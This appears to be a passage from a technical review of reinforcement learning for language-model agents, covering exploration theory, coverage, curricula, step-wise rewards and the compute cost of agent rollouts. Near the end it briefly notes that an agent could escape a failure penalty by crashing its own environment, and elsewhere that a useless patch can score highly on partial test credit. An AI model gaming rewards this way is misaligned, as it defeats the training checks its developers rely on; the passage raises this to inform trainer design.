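The bound for all algorithms applies to the number of samples drawn from the model, which require computation. Active exploration can still find a good response with few scored attempts by choosing attempts for the information they would provide. Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, adds a bonus to the training objective that steers the model towards responses whose reward is still uncertain and might be high. It needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored attempts, however poor the coverage, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a response.

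XPO's update is hard to compute because the bonus complicates the optimisation problem. Foster and colleagues showed that this difficulty extends beyond XPO. No algorithm that draws every attempt from a policy of the same form as the one being trained can be efficient in both scored attempts and running time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. The result applies to any method that explores only by changing the training objective.

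The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, avoids the obstacle by sampling heavily from the starting model and choosing among the results. It first draws many pairs of responses and has a pair scored only if its features differ enough from those of pairs already scored, so the number of scored pairs stays bounded however many it draws. It then fits a reward model to these scores and uses it to pick promising responses from further draws, ignoring the model's predictions for kinds of response that the scored pairs do not cover. Scoring the chosen responses improves the reward model, and the cycle repeats.

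The number of scored attempts no longer depends on coverage, but the number of samples grows in proportion to $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ and to the square of the number of scored attempts. The final policy also needs roughly $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ draws from the starting model for each answer. This is a good trade when scoring takes much more time or money than generating text, as when a laboratory has to synthesise a material. It makes less sense when the checker is a test suite that runs in seconds.

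### Exploring turn by turn

Searching over whole rollouts is wasteful if the agent can search for each step separately. Suppose the ideal agent always takes the right step and the starting model takes it half the time. Ignoring the penalty for moving, the ratio of their probabilities is 2 at each step but $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, over 50 steps. Foster and colleagues define a second coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{cond}}$, as the largest ratio at any single step. They note that $C_{\mathrm{cond}}$ can be at most 2 while $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is at least $2^H$ for a task of $H$ steps.

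Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose cost depends on the smaller coefficient. It learns the last decision first and works backwards, collecting a set of informative partial sequences from which to explore each step. A step can be a single token or a longer piece of text, such as one command, because the cost does not depend on the number of possible actions. The result requires that the best policy can be expressed step by step in the assumed form, which is not guaranteed even if the policy can be expressed that way for whole responses. The other factors in the cost are also much worse than SpannerSampling's, and the paper presents the result as a proof of concept. Li and colleagues use a similar idea in practice when they replay a bug-repair rollout from selected points.

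### What does not carry over to agents

These results assume linear softmax policies. Each response has fixed features, and training learns only a weight for each feature, much as if every layer of the network except the last were frozen. Foster and colleagues call the extension to more realistic models perhaps the most important question they leave open. The results also assume a sampling oracle, meaning the algorithm learns about the model only by requesting samples. Each sample comes with its features but not its probability.

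Their main setting also has deterministic transitions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model writes text, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness comes from the model. But agents act in environments that add their own randomness. A website can change or a server can time out, so a sequence of actions that worked once can fail the next time.

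More importantly for sample cost, an agent cannot write a complete rollout without acting, because each command depends on the output of the one before. Every full draw therefore uses the environment, and SpannerSampling loses most of its main saving, which comes from drawing many responses and testing few. Some of the saving remains within a turn, where the agent can write several candidate commands and run only one. Some also remains when a task is cheap to run but its result is expensive to judge, as with a legal analysis that a lawyer has to read.

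The lower bounds carry over to agents more easily, because a one-turn task is a special case of a task with many turns. The worst case therefore cannot be easier for agents. Ordinary tasks may be easier, because agents often get more feedback than the reward, which is the only feedback in Foster and colleagues' setting. For example, an agent that types a wrong command-line option often gets a help text listing the valid ones, and can then use one it would never have guessed.

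The turn-by-turn algorithm has a version for environments with random transitions, but it must be able to return to earlier situations. A trainer can do this by restoring a container from a snapshot, but can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### Raising coverage before and during training

If RL needs many samples because coverage is poor, a trainer can use supervised learning to improve coverage before RL starts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coverage Principle* that learning to predict the next token also tends to improve coverage of the good responses in the training data, and that longer sequences need not weaken this effect. In their experiments, though, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's fit to the data kept improving, so the prediction loss can be a poor guide to coverage.

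Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by varying it while keeping the RL the same. They rewarded models only for writing one film quotation. Before RL, some models had supervised training in which a fifth of the examples were that quotation.

| Model | Chance of the quotation at the start | After RL | Chance after supervised training | After supervised training and RL |
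|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Without supervised training, only the model that already wrote the quotation 3.5% of the time learned it reliably. But the starting rate alone does not determine the outcome. On a competition mathematics problem, another 7-billion-parameter model started at a 3.9% success rate, and RL with the same kind of pass-or-fail reward raised it only to 10.2%.

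A reward for intermediate steps raised that model to 92.2%. The reward had to be accurate, and Clay and colleagues built it by identifying five key parts of the solution to this one problem. Those parts give the trainer much of the information in a demonstration. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that when a reward is only roughly right, the time needed to find a good response by sampling still grows exponentially with the response's length in the worst case.

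Supervised training can also go on too long. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so all the rollouts in a group succeed or fail together, and GRPO gets no update from that group. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), this happened to 85% of groups at the worst point.

Coverage also changes during RL, but the coefficient leaves this out because it compares the best policy only with the starting model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each batch is larger than a threshold set by coverage, every update produces a model that covers the target better, which makes the next batch more informative. Leaving out constants, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ then takes about $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples, where $C$ is the paper's measure of coverage.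 A learner that uses only samples from the starting model needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$. For an error of 0.01, these come to $4.6C$ and $10{,}000C$. The result again assumes linear softmax policies, and a starting model with poor coverage still needs more samples, since $C$ appears in both formulas.

A curriculum that starts with short tasks reduces the number of samples needed early in training. Motwani and colleagues showed that the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy gradient update grows with the batch size multiplied by the pass rate. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would pass a 50-step task only about 0.5% of the time, so it would need a batch about 200 times as large as on a task it nearly always passes. They proved that the batch size needed grows exponentially with the number of steps when training directly on the longest tasks, but only linearly with a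 curriculum. The proof assumes that the agent retains what it learned in earlier stages.

In experiments on chained mathematics problems, the starting model solved 3.6% of chains of five. After training only on chains of that length, it solved 1.5%. After the same amount of computation on a curriculum that moved from shorter to longer chains, it solved 9.8%. In the curriculum, training on chains of up to three problems raised the pass rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so the next stage began with more than twice as many successes to learn from.

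## Exploration experiments with language model agents

Exploration theory relates the number of attempts a search needs to the model's chance of writing a good action. An agent can also learn about an environment while acting in it, and training can improve or weaken this ability. Most experiments on this ability use small models in text simulations, where researchers can run thousands of rollouts and restore any earlier state.

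### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents into three simulations without giving them a task. In ALFWorld an agent finds and moves household objects, in ScienceWorld it carries out simple experiments, and in TextCraft it makes items from hidden recipes. Each agent had up to 100 steps to learn as much as it could. The researchers extracted a list of checkpoints (places, objects and actions that work) from each simulator's internal state. Checkpoint coverage is the share of this list that the agent discovered, which is different from a starting model's coverage of good answers.

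The agent then summarised its findings, and a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with that summary in its input. The table gives averages over the three simulations.

| Exploring model | Checkpoints found | Change in the fixed model's success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after GRPO on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
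| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks with GRPO cut coverage by about ten points in both models. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after 7 to 12 steps on average. In one bedroom, a task-trained model stopped on its first step, without touching anything. When coverage is low, it is a poor guide to how useful the notes are, since Qwen3-4B explored less after GRPO but its notes did less harm.

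Ye and colleagues then trained agents to explore, using checkpoint coverage as the reward. Each run used up to 38,400 rollouts, in 300 training steps of 128. Qwen3-4B completed 23.4% of tasks before training. Training on tasks alone raised this to 73.9%, and training on exploration alone raised it to 48.7%, although that agent never received a reward for completing a task. Training on five task rollouts for every exploration rollout raised it to 77.2%, with a sixth fewer task attempts than training on tasks alone. Letting this agent explore before each task added another 2.3 points, while exploring first slightly lowered the completion rate of the agent trained only on tasks.

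The checkpoint list provides a lot of extra information, and a real website or code repository doesn't come with one. Exploring first also uses environment steps on every new task. With a budget of ten steps, the notes made the fixed model perform worse.

### Invalid actions and loops

ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens," for every impossible command. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an agent tried to cool a mug with a fridge while standing somewhere else. It repeated the command for its last five steps and reached the 100-step limit.

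*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discourages such loops with a small penalty, one fortieth of the reward for success, on any step that returns text the agent has already seen in that rollout. The first impossible command incurs no penalty because its error message is new, but every later one does, even if the command is different, because the message is the same.

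They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on the same sequence of ALFWorld games, one with the penalty and one without. Each copy trained for 100 steps, with 100 rollouts per step.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an observation, around training step 50 | 66.1% | 51.5% |
| Success in training, around step 50 | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Success in training, around step 100 | 41.9% | 49.3% |
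| Target object found in unseen rooms, after training | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Success in unseen rooms, after training | 34.4% | 52.3% |

Halfway through training, the penalised agent explored more widely but succeeded no more often. The gain in success came later, as one would expect if better exploration caused it. The size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one training run per setting and 128 test episodes per set of rooms.

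After 300 training steps, the penalised agent solved 94.5% of tasks in unseen rooms. GiGPO, a method that assigns credit by comparing actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts, solved 82.8% when Dupty and colleagues retrained it. Both agents were by then issuing valid commands about 97% of the time, so the penalised agent's advantage came mainly from revisiting fewer places. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the penalised agent succeeded 78.3% of the time, compared with a published 65.0% for GiGPO. Repetitive actions made up 40.8% of its actions and 43.3% of GiGPO's, so reduced repetition probably explains little of the difference in success.

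The penalty works in ALFWorld because the simulator draws its messages from a fixed set. In a shell, a timestamp would make a repeated error look new, and a coding agent often has good reason to run the same test twice.

### One problem and one attempt per round

Training an agent requires both finding good actions and identifying which actions led to the reward. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie et al., 2026) removed the second problem by training on one mathematics question, with one answer per round. Each update was multiplied by the reward, which was 1 or 0, so only correct answers changed the model, apart from the effect of a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were not acting as agents.

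Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained on one question, which it solved about 10% of the time at first and every time after roughly 200 rounds. Its accuracy on the full test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from about 2% to about 40%. One question can hardly teach that much mathematics, so the model probably learned to use or present what it already knew. At a 10% pass rate, the first correct answer takes ten rounds on average, so most of the 200 rounds served to make correct answers reliable.

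Making four attempts per round cut training to about 100 rounds. This took less wall-clock time but used 400 attempts instead of 200, and test accuracy was no higher. Larger groups have other uses, but they were less sample-efficient in this simple setting.

Training on questions that the model solved less than 5% of the time had a worse side effect. Llama still learned its question in about 400 rounds, but its test accuracy then collapsed to below where it started. Weighting the update as GRPO does prevented the collapse in two of Llama's five runs and three of Qwen's. It also shortened Llama's training to about 250 rounds, but each round needed four attempts to compute the baseline, so the total was about 1,000 attempts.

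Training failed when Hu and colleagues gave correct answers a reward of 0 and wrong ones −1. Without a baseline, these rewards lower the probability of wrong answers but never reinforce correct ones. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the group's mean reward.

### Starting near the end of a solved task

If an agent almost never completes a task from the beginning, a trainer can let it start near the end. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a recorded successful solution for each training task, restore the environment to a point near the end of that solution, and train the agent to finish from there. Once the agent succeeds often enough (60% of the time in ALFWorld, 78% in WebShop), they move the starting point three turns earlier. This reverse stage continues until the agent can solve most training tasks from the beginning.

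By then the agent's behaviour has narrowed. Late in the reverse stage on WebShop, eight attempts from the same start led to only 2.2 different situations on average. A forward stage corrects this by starting every attempt at the beginning of the task and training on the situations the agent reaches through its own actions. Early in that stage, the average rose to 6.7.

Du and colleagues also split the credit for a rollout between its opening and its continuation. From each starting point the agent plays eight openings, then two continuations from each distinct situation they reach. Suppose four openings lead to situation A, where both continuations succeed, and the other four lead to B, where only one does. The average success rate over the openings is 0.75, so openings that led to A get a credit of 0.25 and those that led to B get −0.25. Both continuations from A get 0 because they did equally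 well, while the successful continuation from B gets 1 and the failed one gets −1. Plain GRPO would give a lucky success from B the same credit as a success from A.

Tests on WebShop with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct show what each part adds:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reverse stage only | 68.8% |
| Reverse and forward stages | 74.7% |
| Both stages, split credit in the reverse stage | 76.6% |
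| Both stages, split credit throughout | 80.2% |

The full method also succeeded more often than the baselines for the same number of environment steps, because rollouts that start near the end are short. That count excludes the steps used to produce the recorded solutions.

The comparisons with other methods are less reliable. On ALFWorld, the 7-billion-parameter agent reached 96.1%, against 77.6% for GRPO, but Du and colleagues took the GRPO figure from an earlier paper. When Ye and colleagues ran GRPO on the same model and benchmark, it reached 94.4%. Their untrained model also scored 54.4%, against 31.2% in the earlier paper, so the set-ups differ. Such differences could account for most of the apparent 18.5-point gain.

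### Scoring each step against an expert's

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward an agent for each step that resembles an expert's. They cut an expert solution into steps and show the model the problem with the expert's steps up to some point. The model reasons in its own words and then proposes the next step. The reward is

$$R=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the model's step and the expert's, and $M$ is the length of the stretches that match. GRPO then compares eight proposals for the same step. Because the rewards vary by degree, a group can provide a training signal even if none of its proposals would lead to a solution.

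Matching text is a crude measure of whether a step is good. If the expert typed `ls src` to list a directory, comparing characters gives a score of 0.57 to `find src`, which lists the same files, and 0.62 to `ls test`, which lists the wrong directory. Longer steps give more text to compare, but the expert's wording still earns a higher reward than an equally good alternative.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics questions lowered its average over four benchmarks from 24.6% to 16.3%. Ordinary RL on the same questions left the average at 24.5%, an older reverse curriculum raised it to 26.6%, and the step-wise reward raised it to 27.6%. Following the step-wise reward with ordinary RL gave 28.3%. The differences among the RL methods are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, the step-wise method scored 16.7% and the reverse curriculum 13.3%, a difference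 of one question.

Deng and colleagues turned 5,000 bug repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 single-step exercises and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The model fixed 8.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, up from 3.2% before training. SWE-Gym-7B, which another team had fine-tuned on demonstrations, fixed 4.2%, but its demonstrations were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. In the evaluation, the model had to find the faulty files and then write a patch, instead of working in a shell over many turns.

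This training uses no environment samples, because the expert's record already contains the output of every earlier command and the reward is computed only by comparing text. The method's requirements are close to those of supervised fine-tuning, with extra computation for the eight proposals.

### Choosing which answers to have judged

A trainer can save human effort by asking people to judge only informative comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested this on human preference data, where the feedback is a choice between two responses to a prompt. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 responses to each prompt. A reward model with 100 small added networks then predicts which response in each pair a person would prefer. The method sends the pair on which the networks disagree most to be judged, because that choice would be the most informative.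 For a question about the sentiment of a comment, it chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than two differently worded versions of "positive".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard approach that used 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the models after every 64 choices instead of collecting all the responses from the starting model. The projected 1,000-fold saving at a million choices extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the data. A large reward model simulated the human choices, so the gain might be smaller with real people, whose judgements are less consistent.

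Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work. Like SpannerSampling, their method would suit agents whose work takes few resources to run but many to judge, because every extra rollout uses the environment.

### What the remedies need besides a reward

A common argument for RL is that it needs only a reward, whereas supervised learning needs somebody to demonstrate the task. The methods that reduce RL's sample use mostly lose this advantage.

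| Remedy | What it needs besides a task reward | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for finding checkpoints | A list from the environment's internal state | Household, science and crafting simulations; 4 and 7 billion parameters |
| Penalty for repeated observations | Observations that can be compared as text | Simulated household and shop; 1.5 billion |
| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | A successful solution per training task, and restoring mid-task states | Simulated household and shop; 1.5 and 7 billion |
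| Reward for similarity to an expert's step | Expert solutions that divide into steps | Mathematics and bug repair; 3 and 7 billion |
| Choosing uncertain comparisons | A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and many draws per judgement | Chat preferences; 9 billion |

The repetition penalty has the fewest requirements. The curriculum and the similarity reward both need solved examples, which a trainer could also use for supervised fine-tuning before RL. A fair test of how many samples they need would therefore compare them with fine-tuning followed by RL, as Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment did. Fine-tuning on the solutions and then applying RL scored 17.4%, well below the untrained model, so how the trainer uses the demonstrations matters a great deal for a small model with 1,000 hard examples.

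Two other approaches avoid expert solutions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, reuse the openings of the agent's earlier rollouts. If most attempts in a group fail, they restart some partway through a successful rollout, and if most succeed, they restart some partway through a failed one. This moves the pass rate towards 50%, where a pass-or-fail reward carries the most information, but the agent must succeed at a task at least once before it can restart from a successful rollout. Pu and colleagues argue for keeping the plain outcome reward and sampling more rollouts. In their view, denser rewards and other additions compensate for an exploration budget that researchers have kept too small. This approach stays closest to the idea that RL needs only a reward, but it requires more environment samples.

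### Larger models and real software

Household and shop simulations are easier to search than most real environments. In Du and colleagues' set-up, every message from the environment lists the currently available actions, which a shell does not do. Restoring a simulated kitchen is also much easier than restoring a live website.

Larger models may need less help with exploration. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of Ye and colleagues' checkpoints without special training, and Dupty and colleagues expect larger models to loop less. But large models still struggled with long tasks. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that as simulated physical tasks grew longer, the success rate of GPT-5 models fell from 92.6% to 7.4%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 96.3% to 3.7%. It tested these 2025 models without further training, so it does not show whether any of the remedies would help.

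On real software, RL can fail to make any progress when successes are too rare. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 bug-repair tasks from SWE-bench. The run was numerically stable, but the average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 when the run stopped at step 146. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. Li and colleagues' agent, also with 14 billion parameters, solved 36.4% of SWE-bench Verified after plain GRPO, so parameter count alone does not determine whether RL makes progress.

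An obvious remedy is to give partial credit for each test passed, but some tests reveal much more than others. If 100 tests already passed before the repair and one more checks the bug, a useless patch can score 100/101, or 0.99. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups tests that reject the same patches, so that a hundred redundant tests no longer outweigh the important one, and gives more weight to groups that few kinds of patch pass. On software benchmarks, this reward beat both the all-or-nothing reward and the plain fraction of tests passed, whether the agent had one, two, four or eight attempts.

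Restoring earlier states also works on software, but it takes more computation. *SPROUT*, by Liu and colleagues, reviews earlier attempts together with the checker's feedback, picks turns worth revisiting and writes a corrective first move for each. The agent then continues on its own from a restored copy of the environment. Li and colleagues' replay method credits a selected action with the difference between the rollout's final result and the result of trying something else at that point. It gains about five points over plain GRPO and uses 71% more processor time. This gain is much smaller than the simulations suggest.

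## What a rollout costs to run: measurements from training systems

When successes are rare, the simplest solution is to sample more rollouts, and most of the more sophisticated methods also need extra rollouts or computation. The processor time a rollout takes depends largely on how graphics processors (GPUs) run a language model, because they process existing text much faster than they generate new text. Supervised training on stored experience mostly processes existing text, whereas RL generates new rollouts and then trains on them.

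### Reading, writing and the cache

A model first processes many input tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, decoding, it writes its reply one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the model computes intermediate results that it needs again for each later token, so serving software caches them in GPU memory to avoid recomputing them.

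An agent's input grows with every turn, which makes the cache essential. Suppose a rollout has 50 turns and each adds 1,500 tokens of reasoning, commands and output. It ends at 75,000 tokens. Without a cache, the model would process 1,500 tokens in the first turn, 3,000 in the second and 75,000 in the last:

$$1{,}500\times(1+2+\dots+50)=1{,}912{,}500$$

One supervised training pass over the finished rollout processes the 75,000 tokens once and computes gradients. RL needs that pass too, in addition to running the rollout.

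*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured rollouts of about this size while training a 35-billion-parameter model to fix bugs. The average rollout grew from 47 turns and 43,500 tokens early in training to 83 turns and 90,900 tokens by the end. The text roughly doubled, but the number of tokens to process without a cache would have risen almost fourfold, from 1.0 million to 3.8 million, because that number grows with the square of the number of turns.

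Even with a high cache hit rate, a model still has to process many input tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Reflection AI's training of its model Beam, in which more than 94% of the input came from the cache. For much of the training, the remaining input still contained more tokens than the model generated. In the 50-turn example, perfect reuse would give a hit rate of about 96%. At 94%, the model would process about 115,000 tokens, about 1.5 times as many as the rollout contains.

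Writing still takes most of the time. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) timed reading and writing while a 30-billion-parameter model worked on SWE-bench tasks. In the interval they analysed, the model's input made up 96.7% of the tokens and took 26.5% of the time, while the 3.3% it wrote took 73.5%. Writing a token therefore took about 80 times as long as reading one. Whenever a command returns new output, the GPU has to read it, which slows its writing for the other rollouts it is serving. Using separate GPUs for reading and writing made rollouts 9.7% faster with batches of 32 but 6.1% slower with batches of 96.

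A single rollout can also take a long time because the model generates its tokens one after another. LMSYS (2026), a group that works on software for serving models, ran Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at about 113 tokens per second for one request. At that speed, 30,000 tokens take 4.4 minutes to generate, not counting the time spent running commands. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks the guesses in parallel, raised the speed to about 423 tokens per second.

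A small model that guesses the large model's next tokens goes out of date as RL changes the large one, and it takes up GPU capacity. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore took the guesses from earlier rollouts, which often contain the same stretches of code. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, this made rollouts 1.4 times as fast under light load. Under heavy load, the GPUs had no spare capacity for checking guesses, but sending each request to a GPU that already held its history in the cache made rollouts up to 1.6 times as fast. Memory limits this caching, since one long request can fill tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the server deletes some caches and has to process those histories again.

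These differences affect estimates of what RL costs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that RL achieves 5% to 20% of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed, and that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning achieve 15% to 35%. Neither range was measured, and the article's appendix gives 1% to 10% for RL. Using the geometric midpoint of each range, an arithmetic operation in RL needs 2.3 times as much GPU time as one in supervised training if RL achieves 5% to 20%, and 7 times as much if it achieves 1% to 10%.

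### One copy for writing, another for training

The copies of the model that generate rollouts need memory for caches, while the copy in training needs it for gradients and intermediate results. Large developers usually put them on separate GPUs, and the trainer sends out new weights as it updates them. A full copy of Beam at 16-bit precision takes 934 GiB, which requires 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Reflection AI's system copies the weights directly from the trainer's memory, because saving and reloading a file for every update would take too long. Each update also makes the cached histories out of date, so at its next turn the agent has to process the whole conversation again with the new weights.

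Reflection AI used up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for generating rollouts, about 4.5 times as many. Twelve runs produced more than 80 million rollouts, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training did, though not all of them were long agent tasks.

The two copies also have to assign the same probabilities to the same text. This is harder in a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. If the training copy picks different subnetworks, it computes the wrong probabilities for the rollout's tokens. Reflection AI and Du's team therefore record which subnetworks are chosen during the rollout and reuse those choices in training. With this method, the two copies' probabilities in the LEGO-RL system had a correlation of 0.999. An early version shifted the recorded choices by one token, which lowered the correlation to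 0.75 even though the system appeared to run normally.

### How much of the time goes to rollouts

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench with 32 GPUs for rollouts and 8 for training. Rollouts still took 81.8% of the run time, 4.5 times as long as training, and with four times as many GPUs, they used 18 times as much GPU time.

Adding GPUs speeds up rollouts less and less, because each worker handles fewer rollouts but still has to load all the weights from memory for every token it generates. Going from 16 to 24 GPUs cut rollout time by 10.3%, and going to 32 cut it by another 8.9% of the original time. Zhu's team estimated that even with unlimited GPUs and one rollout per worker, the rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the training that follows.

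In the LEGO-RL runs, a rollout took 920 seconds on average. The agent's own work, which includes writing and running commands, took 91.3% of that time, container setup took 2.3%, and the final tests took 3.9%. The trainer spent 40.8% of its time waiting for rollouts when the agent ran in the OpenHands harness, and 66.1% when it ran in the Claude Code harness.

Supervised training on stored rollouts avoids most of this cost because it needs only the rollouts already collected. Some methods, such as that of Gou and colleagues, also need new text from a teacher.

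### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the GPUs finish a whole batch of rollouts with one set of weights before the update starts, so the batch takes as long as its slowest rollout. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *HEDDLE* that the slowest rollout took more than four times as long as the median. In the LEGO-RL measurements, the slowest 1% of rollouts took at least 4.1 times as long as the median.

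If 64 rollouts run in parallel and 63 of them take 10 minutes but one takes 40, the update has to wait 40 minutes instead of 10. On average, the 64 slots are busy for only 26% of that time.

Training with GRPO adds a second wait, because the trainer cannot compute any advantage until every rollout in the group has finished. *Pacemaker* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a group of eight in which seven rollouts finished within 148 seconds and the last took 470 seconds. In a batch of 64 such groups, the first 48 were complete after 314 seconds and the other 16 after 501 seconds, so waiting for the last 16 groups took up 37% of the total rollout time.

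Larger groups are more likely to contain a slow rollout. If one rollout in 20 is slow, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with 81% of groups of 32. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 to find rare successes when rewards are sparse, but groups that large also lengthen the wait in a synchronous system.

Trainers cannot sort tasks by length beforehand, because attempts at the same task vary in length. One agent may pass its first test and stop, while another fails it and takes several more turns to fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues use a small model to predict each rollout's remaining length after every turn. Their system gives priority and more GPUs to each of the rollouts predicted to be longest, which raised throughput by up to 2.5 times over existing systems.

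### Training on rollouts from older weights

Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting because the generating copies keep starting new rollouts while the trainer works on finished ones. In the LEGO-RL comparison, synchronous training completed three steps in 7.5 hours and asynchronous training completed seven. The synchronous run had slower GPUs for training. After correcting for this, Du's team estimated 1.9 hours per step for synchronous training and 1.0 for asynchronous. At an hour per step, one of their full runs of 126 steps would take a little over five days. By comparison, LMSYS trained a low-rank adapter for Kimi K3 on single-answer mathematics in 12 hours, raising its AIME 2024 score from 43.3% to 76.7%.

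Starting more rollouts in advance soon stops helping. For a 124-billion-parameter model on 96 GPUs, Qu and colleagues measured 591 seconds of rollout time per step when batches did not overlap and 501 seconds when the next batch could start early. Allowing two or three batches to start early generated more tokens, but rollout time rose slightly from 501 seconds to 505 and 512 seconds, because the extra rollouts competed for cache memory with the slow ones the trainer was waiting for.

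Asynchronous training also produces stale data. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the weights have changed, so the rollout shows what an older model would do. The developers of GLM-5, released in February 2026, correct for this by recording the probability of each token when the model writes it. The trainer then computes

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rollout}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

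If a token had a probability of 0.20 when the agent wrote it and has a probability of 0.25 under the current model, its ratio is 1.25. The trainer multiplies the token's gradient by this ratio because the current model would write the token more often than the old one did. If the ratio falls outside a set range around 1, the trainer ignores the token. Recording the original probabilities also removes the need to store old versions of the model.

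GLM-5's trainer discards a rollout if the oldest weights that produced it are too many versions behind, which wastes environment samples. The longest rollouts span the most updates, so the rule tends to discard those that took the most time to generate and shift the training data towards tasks that finish quickly. Xu and colleagues give staleness and this bias towards short rollouts as reasons to make synchronous training faster instead of abandoning it.

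A rollout can also fail because its container crashes. GLM-5's trainer excludes these rollouts because they provide no information about the agent. If more than half of a group's rollouts remain, the trainer fills the gaps with copies of them. Otherwise, it drops the group. In the LEGO-RL runs, infrastructure failures and timeouts removed 2.4% to 7.1% of rollouts. Excluding every crash could let an agent escape the penalty for failing by crashing its own environment. DeepSeek's trainer counts such a crash as a failed rollout, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

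Some systems reduce staleness by changing the weights in the middle of a rollout. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pauses the unfinished rollout, loads the new weights and lets the agent continue from the same text. One rollout can then contain tokens from several versions of the model, so the system has to record each token's probability under the version that generated it. It also discards rollouts that lag too far behind.

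Even with these updates, a rollout that finishes early under GRPO goes stale while it waits for the slowest rollout in its group. Reflection AI found that version differences between rollouts in the same group were the largest source of staleness in Beam's training, ahead of version changes during a rollout and time spent waiting for the trainer.

A critic avoids this wait because it can score each rollout as soon as it arrives. Bai and colleagues compared a critic with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps and testing it on three years of AIME problems. When the model wrote a single answer, GRPO was 9.9 points ahead after 100 steps and 1.7 points ahead at the end. When the model could run Python code over several turns, GRPO was 6.0 points ahead after 100 steps, but the critic was 1.4 points ahead at the end. The critic started slowly because it had not yet learned to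 predict rewards, and in the first steps its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Starting with small groups and switching to single rollouts once the critic was accurate removed most of the early gap. The final differences are small, and mathematics with a Python tool is much simpler than repairing a repository, but the comparison gives some support to the developers who have returned to critics for long tasks.

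### Sandboxes and graders

Each rollout's container is a kind of sandbox, an isolated environment that the system deletes or resets afterwards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of sandboxes running at once on a single cluster, and the next version, V4.1, raised the demand to millions. Kimi K3's agent training used 51 million small virtual machines, according to the commentator codepointer's summary of its technical report, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

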